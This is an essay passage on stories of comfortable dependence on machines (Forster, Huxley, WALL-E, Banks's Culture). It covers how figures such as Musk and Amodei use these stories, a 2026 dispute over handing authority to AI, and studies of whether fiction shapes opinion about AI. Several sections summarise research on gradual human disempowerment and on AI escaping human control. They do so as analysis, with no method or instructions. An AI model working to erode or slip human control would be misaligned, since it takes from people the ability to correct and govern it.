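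The comparison with parents is also less reassuring than it sounds. Parents stop tying a child's shoelaces because one day they won't be there to do it. That reason doesn't apply to a machine that will always be there, and an adult might fairly ask what she is practising for. If she can order the machine to do a task for her anyway, she probably will on a busy morning, or she'll buy a more obliging machine from another company. If she can't, the machine is overriding her wishes for her own good. This would be much milder than Williamson's paternalism, since it leaves her with more to do, not less, but she would still have to live by a machine's opinion of what is good for her.

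The hardest case is someone who doesn't want to be independent. A machine that learned Vashti's preferences from her behaviour would infer that she likes her armchair. To refuse her anything, it would have to guess what she would have wanted if she had grown up differently.

Russell knows that machines can shape what people want. He complained in the interview that a video recommendation system "will try to modify you into a more predictable clicker", which is a small commercial version of Huxley's conditioning. He doesn't accept contentment as an excuse. When the interviewer suggested building conscious machines that would be happy whenever they satisfied people, Russell replied that nobody would want a human being to be drugged into enjoying permanent servitude. His remedy therefore seems to need machines that protect people's independence before people stop wanting it, and somebody would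 have to decide how much independence to protect.

### *WALL-E* in research papers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika list enfeeblement among eight hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They describe people losing know-how as they increasingly delegate important work to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself, and they compare the outcome to *WALL-E*. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they and Thomas Woodside argue that companies that hand work to AI would outcompete those that don't, people who lost their jobs would struggle to find new ones, and eventually hardly anyone would have a reason to learn difficult skills.

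The film is only a quick comparison, and the argument does not depend on it. It is also a weak comparison, because competition hardly explains the passengers' helplessness in *WALL-E*, where one company owned everything. Viewers who remember that the passengers learn to farm might even take the film as a reason not to worry.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from economics, politics and culture instead of from a story. Governments and companies have treated people reasonably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace those people, governments and companies will have less reason to treat them well, and people who have lost economic power will find it harder to use political power to get it back. People could lose their influence this way even if they stayed strong and capable, so the helpless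 passengers in *WALL-E* would be a rather misleading picture of it.

Kane interviewed the historian Jill Lepore about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (August 2026). Lepore argues that machines belonging to corporations are replacing governments that rule by consent, and she finds Forster's "The Machine Stops" terrifyingly prescient. Vashti's room fits her argument well, but the story's politics don't, because nobody owns Forster's Machine or is really in charge of it, whereas Lepore's Artificial State has owners whom people can oppose. She sees signs of its fall in communities fighting new data centres. She also says that the people building it read a lot of science fiction but misread it.

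### Musk and optional work

Elon Musk is probably the best known of those readers. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he predicted that AI might exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, and that by 2036 robots would produce so much that money wouldn't matter. Work would be optional, like growing vegetables when the shop sells better ones. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, pressed him about jobs, he recommended the Culture novels as the best vision of an AI future he had read.

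He had been recommending them for some time. In November, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "In those books, money doesn't exist. It's kind of interesting." A month later, another Fortune article (2025) reported that he had named them on a podcast as his best "imagining" of such a world.

Musk reasons that an economy is just the production of goods and services, so a vast number of intelligent robots would make it almost infinite. His prediction doesn't depend on Banks's novels, but they add a picture of people enjoying the result.

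Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his old remark that people might become, at best, the machines' pet Labradors, and he replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures". She had started reading *Excession* because of him, and later told him that she didn't find its future very appealing because humans lack agency in it. Musk answered, "They have agency", and then added, "In their small way."

Comparing humans to Labradors is closer to Banks's view than it may sound, since he placed the Culture's humans somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites. But unlike Labradors, they can vote on collective decisions and leave, as the Peace faction did, taking whole Orbitals with it. If happiness were all that mattered, Huxley's World State would be as good a society as the Culture.

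Musk also said it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly cleverer than himself. He hopes it will care about humanity, and thinks a curious, truth-seeking AI will probably help people to flourish. Banks relied on curiosity in much the same way when he designed the Minds, but it doesn't guarantee kindness in a real machine any more than in a fictional one. Musk isn't always as calm about this as the gardening suggests. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day.

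### Who would own the robots

In 2018 Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and he has named SpaceX craft after Banks's ships. In *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, a 2025 Literary Hub essay, Carroll complains that Musk fell for a spacefaring utopia without looking closely at how it works. The Culture has no money or private property, for example, and Carroll also finds its people's casual changes of sex hard to reconcile with Musk's views on gender. One of the worst villains in the series, Joiler Veppers in *Surface Detail*, is an absurdly rich man.

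When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that Banks was a socialist, Musk said he wasn't sure he would entirely agree. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends him against another critic, who accused him of misunderstanding the novels.

Carroll accepts that readers can love a book without sharing its author's politics, but ownership is harder to set aside because it helps explain why nobody in the Culture needs money. Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, write that Musk "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture". They accuse him of confusing the ability to produce things with the right to have them, and point out that people still starve although the world already knows how to grow enough food for everyone. When Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or keep them and sell what they made, he talked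 instead about how clever AI would become.

Musk thinks governments should provide income by sending people cheques, and that this won't cause inflation if the supply of goods grows faster than the supply of money. But someone who lives on a cheque depends on whoever decides to send it. The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar point in reply to Musk. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Khosla said money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and he has warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced insecurity. Citizens of the Culture don't need cheques, but they depend on the Minds to keep the factories running.

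The historian Niall Ferguson says that anyone who wants to understand AI must read the Culture novels, but he doubts that they describe a likely future. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) says the novels assume that AI produces limitless abundance, that its priorities match those of people, that intergalactic travel is possible, and that the universe contains many civilisations. He calls the first two assumptions very unlikely. The other two hardly matter to Musk's prediction, because robots could make people rich without anyone leaving Earth, and the Culture mostly stays in one galaxy.

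Ferguson could be right about one of the first two assumptions and wrong about the other, because AI might create enormous wealth without caring about people, or care about them without making everything free. Musk has his own argument for abundance, based on robots, but he can't rely on Banks to show that the machines will be kind, because Banks never explained how the Minds became so decent.

Ferguson also finds the contrast between the AI-run Culture and its fascistic enemies too crude. This complaint is more awkward for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he drew a political lesson from one of those enemies, the Empire of Azad.

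### Amodei and the game of Azad

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how AI might transform health, poverty and politics. Near the start he says he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because it leads people to take such predictions less seriously. Near the end he retells *The Player of Games*. In his account, Gurgeh beats the Emperor at a game that a ruthless, competitive society designed, and he does it by playing in a way that reflects the Culture's values. Amodei similarly thinks that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy tend to win in the real world, because they are hard to argue with and many small decisions in their favour add up.

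Banks does suggest that Gurgeh wins by playing like the Culture. But Amodei leaves out that Gurgeh's own side blackmailed and deceived him to get him to play, which makes it odd to credit his victory to autonomy. The Emperor also doesn't accept the lesson, and responds to defeat with a massacre.

Amodei uses the novel to argue about values, and doesn't address whether people should depend on Minds. He comes closer to that question elsewhere in the essay, where, Mills reports, he imagines one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. People in the Culture don't have to earn their living from the Minds, so in this respect Amodei's example would give machines more influence over daily life than Banks did.

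Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also praised the Culture novels in interviews as a hopeful picture of a future with advanced AI. He uses them more to encourage than to argue, so what he leaves out matters less. He evidently thinks safe machines will take effort to build, since The Economist reports that he recently proposed an American body through which AI companies would test their models for dangers.

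### The dispute of November 2026

Mills and Castro both covered the November argument among AI leaders over handing decisions to superintelligent machines, and neither reports anyone citing a novel or film.

Mills described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. On this view, for example, people should drive far less once the figures show that machines drive more safely. If machines can also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills quoted a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

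Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though only some of them thought it would be good. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

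Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing government to AI but often favours letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which had published them, stood by its report.

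Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car, but less clear when machines do thousands of tasks that a government relies on. A parliament that can't run the power supply or check a medicine without AI may have the right to overrule the machines but no practical way to do it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore".

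Amodei accepts part of this worry. He says people may need to slow or stop some kinds of automation, especially when AI helps build its own successors without enough human supervision. Machines already do some of that work at his own company, Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said its AI model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of its code in September.

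## Whether the stories change beliefs, and whether they should

People who cite "The Machine Stops" or the Culture novels in arguments about AI presumably expect the stories to persuade somebody. Researchers can test whether stories change what people think about machines, and several have tried. Whether a story should change anyone's mind is a separate question, since its events happened only because a writer chose them.

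### Four hopes and four fears

In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted English-language Western stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for *ease*, or freedom from drudgery, and fear *obsolescence*, or being put out of work. They hope for *gratification*, with machines helping them enjoy their free time, and fear *alienation*, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. They hope for *immortality* and fear *inhumanity*, in which people who extend their lives become more machine than human. They hope for *dominance* and fear an *uprising*, in which a country's powerful machines turn on it. Cave and Dihal explained the pairs again that year in a survey paper with Kate Coughlan of the BBC.

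Cave and Dihal think each hope is unstable because the conditions that would fulfil it also make the paired fear possible. Stories of comfortable dependence mostly belong to the pairs about ease and gratification. Vashti's armchair gives her ease, and her blue plate lets her talk to thousands of friends, though she prefers not to meet them in person. Obsolescence, the fear paired with ease, fits these stories less well because it is mainly about losing jobs, and Huxley's Deltas all have jobs. The Culture fulfils all four hopes, including gratification through drug glands and dominance through warships.

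For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and weighted the answers to represent the population. The 85 percent who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and fear. They said whether they had already come across the idea, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely, and 1 to 3 as concerned.

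| Hope or fear | What people read, in short | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely on machines too much, and they replace people | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | AI is the perfect friend and meets every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
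| Immortality | AI transforms medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Dominance | AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

In the survey by Cave and colleagues, more people worried about relying too much on machines than about machines becoming more powerful than us. But the survey's sentence about obsolescence combined over-reliance with machines replacing people in jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues admit that this wording mixed up obsolescence with alienation, so someone who feared only for her job would have given the same answer as someone who feared becoming like Vashti.

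Nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about gratification, even though the sentence describing it, about a friend who always listens, sounds wholly pleasant. Many people evidently distrust that kind of comfort without needing a story in which it goes wrong.

These figures are now old. Euronews (2026) reported in May that about four in ten respondents to a King's College London survey thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages. People still seem to notice ease first. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask British adults about AI, 53 percent brought up productivity, the most common topic.

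### What films do to opinions

Surveys like these can't show where people's opinions came from. Fiction is an obvious possible source, and the best-known stories are about machines revolting. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

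Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such films turn people against autonomous weapons, and described their 2018 results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which science fiction films and series they had seen. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to people's opinions. Half the sample answered the film questions first, and that reminder had no significant effect overall either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. People choose what they watch, so heavy viewers may already have been warier of the weapons. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that films influence opinion, though only among people who have already seen many of them.

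*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found even less. The researchers interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, measuring their support for AI on a five-point scale. Each step up in how often people watched science fiction went with a change of 0.02 points over those six months, too little to distinguish from zero. Each step up in following technology news went with a rise of 0.10 points. Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Watching it went with growing support among people who followed a lot of technology news, and with falling support among people who often talked about technology. These combinations explained less than one percent of the differences in people's later opinions.

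Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, followed by *I, Robot*. Remembering a film didn't predict whether people supported AI.

The closest study to a test of stories about comfortable dependence is *Meaning Through Fiction*, in which Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 students watched a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot had a clearer idea of what such machines could do for old people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot rose by only 0.16 points, which could easily be chance.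 With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of the robot made some students feel that it suited them and put others off. If stories of comfortable dependence have the same effect, two people could understand the *Axiom* equally well and disagree about whether to board. But *Robot and Frank* is about one old man and his helper, not a whole society handed over to machines.

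Stories may also change opinions that researchers did not expect them to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. It is hard to know whether dystopias of comfort would have the same effect, since "The Machine Stops" has no tyrant to overthrow and violence would not have repaired the Machine.

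The largest recent experiments tested what happens when a story is about the reader's own life, though they weren't about AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about how a future event would affect them. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

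Writing about their own lives made the danger feel closer to people than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and a third of one is a modest but noticeable shift.) The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, writing about their own lives raised people's support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but their support for funding science by only 0.16. People who knew little about the subject beforehand tended to change more.

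Participants in these experiments didn't learn how likely a satellite attack was, but many became more willing to spend money on preventing one. Some may have had a good reason, if writing the story taught them how much they relied on satellites. Others may just have found the danger easier to picture. If stories about comfortable dependence work the same way, a vivid one could influence people considerably, but no one seems to have tested this. None of these experiments had people read Forster, Huxley or Banks, so they provide very little evidence about whether stories of comfort change beliefs.

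### A future people can't picture

Stories might affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half of them before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI, then a very good one, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

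Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. The students described bad futures easily, usually by referring to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. A student also brought up *WALL-E* when describing a really bad world in which machines do everything and people sit at home feeling useless. Descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Most were about ease, and some involved little more than robots washing the dishes.

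Few of the students believed the bad futures they described well. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was completely unrealistic, while most said it exaggerated real problems. A few had become more hopeful about AI because the films seemed unfairly gloomy. But doubting the dystopias didn't help any of the students describe a better future. A student who had read Banks might have described a good future that offered more than clean dishes, though 45 of the 60 said they didn't like science fiction.

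Sixty students can't represent the public, and they may be able to imagine more than they could describe in an hour. Still, the interviews fit the experiments fairly well. People easily recall frightening stories and take much of what they talk about from them, but the stories don't reliably change what people support. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that the effect is complex and depends heavily on context.

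### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks stories do more harm than that. In October 2007 he published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. *Fictional evidence* means events in a story that someone treats as if they showed what would happen in reality. He begins by complaining that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, the other person immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

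Yudkowsky thinks people treat films like *The Terminator* as history from another planet much like Earth, though he accepts that almost nobody takes them for prophecies. When people hear about a plan to build a very clever AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, just as they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state. He once made the same mistake himself when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that he was fictional.

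A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30 percent chance and another 20 percent, and admit that she doesn't know about the rest. Every detail the novelist adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose that six features of "The Machine Stops" each had an even chance of happening, independently of the others: a single worldwide system, life underground, people in separate rooms, engineers who each know only one part, a ban on respirators, and a fault in the repair equipment. The chance of all six happening would be one in 64. Forster joins them into a single sequence that readers remember by its title, so readers don't experience them as six separate uncertain events.

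Yudkowsky himself puts the argument in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a possibility. It might take 100 bits to single out a future as particular as *The Matrix*. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing over the last two. The starting question also shapes what people discuss. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win the war, and forget to ask how many different kinds of mind might be built. Similarly, someone who has to choose between the *Axiom* and the Culture may never consider a future in which machines do half the work and people quarrel over the rest.

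The argument depends on two psychological claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that a vivid story makes its outcome feel more probable. That may happen, but the studies of robots and weapons found little general change in opinion, and most of the Budapest students discounted what they had seen. The second is that a story keeps people from thinking of alternatives. The Budapest students are a good example, since they rejected the films' predictions but had hardly any of their own. Yudkowsky considered this the worst damage, because it stops people from using their own imaginations.

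### Why comfort rarely lasts in a story

Some outcomes hardly ever appear in fiction because they would be dull. Yudkowsky's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

A society that stays comfortable also offers little drama, which is why one of the Budapest students found bad futures easier to imagine than a world where everyone is happy. A writer therefore has to make the comfort fail, send in someone who can't stand it, or find trouble elsewhere. Forster breaks the Machine, and Huxley brings John to London. Clarke's city runs smoothly for a billion years, but he writes about the short time when somebody gets out and changes it. Banks leaves the Culture comfortable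 and sets most of his plots at its borders.

The number of comfortable societies that collapse in fiction is therefore almost no evidence of how many would collapse in reality. Even if 99 out of 100 would last forever, writers would still be drawn to the one that collapsed. Banks's solution misleads in a different way, because he seldom shows characters who have had nothing urgent to do for two hundred years.

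Stories also tend to show quick disasters rather than slow ones. Several writers on AI risk fear something like this: people lose their influence over several generations, never notice a particular day when it happened, and go on living pleasantly. That would be hard to turn into a film. Butler came close to it in "The Book of the Machines", which, as a treatise inside a novel, doesn't need a plot.

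Readers who correct for this bias by believing the opposite of whatever happens in stories would make an equally bad mistake. Writers choose collapses because they are exciting, which doesn't make real ones any less likely. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a serious worry about AI because it sounds like science fiction. An engineer who warns that nobody understands the whole of a city's water system deserves the same hearing whether or not Forster wrote a similar story.

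### Stories as thought experiments

A story can help someone find out what she values even if it is worthless as a forecast. Nozick could ask whether people would enter an experience machine without showing that anyone could build one, and novelists can do the same. Yudkowsky discussed the Culture in December 2008, a little over a year after warning against treating fiction as evidence. He was consistent, because he was asking whether people would want to live beside Minds, not whether Minds would ever exist.

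A story can also show what a rule allows. "With Folded Hands" would be a fair objection to a proposal to build machines whose only aim is to guard people from harm. The objection is to what the rule leaves out, so it would hold even if no real machine would ever behave like Williamson's.

Novels make untidy thought experiments because an author changes the food, the laws, the furniture and people's looks all at once. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose a more controlled version, in which researchers would simulate a future technology, give different people different variations of it, and measure their attitudes and behaviour. Rahwan and his colleagues admit that many scientists avoid such work because its results may not be valid. One reason for doubt is that participants might spend only an hour in the simulated future before going home.

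A reader of "The Machine Stops" can learn that she would object to a life like Vashti's. If, even with a Machine that never broke down, it would bother her that Vashti can't tell whether her son is sad, she has learned something about what she cares about, although nobody will ever build the Machine. Another reader may not be bothered, just as Vashti wasn't. The story can't prove either reader wrong, but it gives them a specific case to disagree about.

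"The Machine Stops" can't show that systems like its Machine collapse. Forster decided that the Mending Apparatus would break and that nothing else could mend it. He could have given it a spare, and the Machine would have kept running. To find out which version is more realistic, someone would have to study real systems, such as power grids and telephone networks, to count how often they fail for good rather than for a few hours, and to see whether engineers who each know one part can trace a fault that lies between them. Forster's account of people who get used to stinking water and stop complaining is a good suggestion about where to look. It might turn out to be true, but the evidence would have to come from real systems.

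Forster also makes a less obvious prediction, that people whose needs are met by machines will stop touching one another and lose interest in anything they haven't heard at tenth hand. Because this feels like part of the description of Vashti's life, a reader who hates that life may wrongly think she has also learned that automation leads to it. A warning about AI needs both the value judgement that it would be bad to live like Vashti and the psychological claim that people would become like her if machines did everything for them.

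The same test gives much the same result for the Culture as for Forster's story. The Minds are good because Banks says they are, and nothing in the novels can prove him wrong. Another novelist could have given them the same powers and made them cruel. A reader who would happily live among machines that kind has learned something about her values, but not whether very intelligent machines would be kind or would stay kind for nine thousand years.

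Even the judgement about values needs care, because Banks has removed the risk. A reader who would move to the Culture tomorrow already knows what the Minds are like. If one in ten ships bound for the Culture left its passengers for good with the humanoids in Williamson's Two Rivers, many of Banks's admirers would probably stay at home, though their opinion of the Culture hadn't changed. A woman with an illness that only the Minds could cure might still go. The wisdom of either choice would depend on whether the real figure was one ship in ten or one in a million, and Banks's novels contain no information about that.
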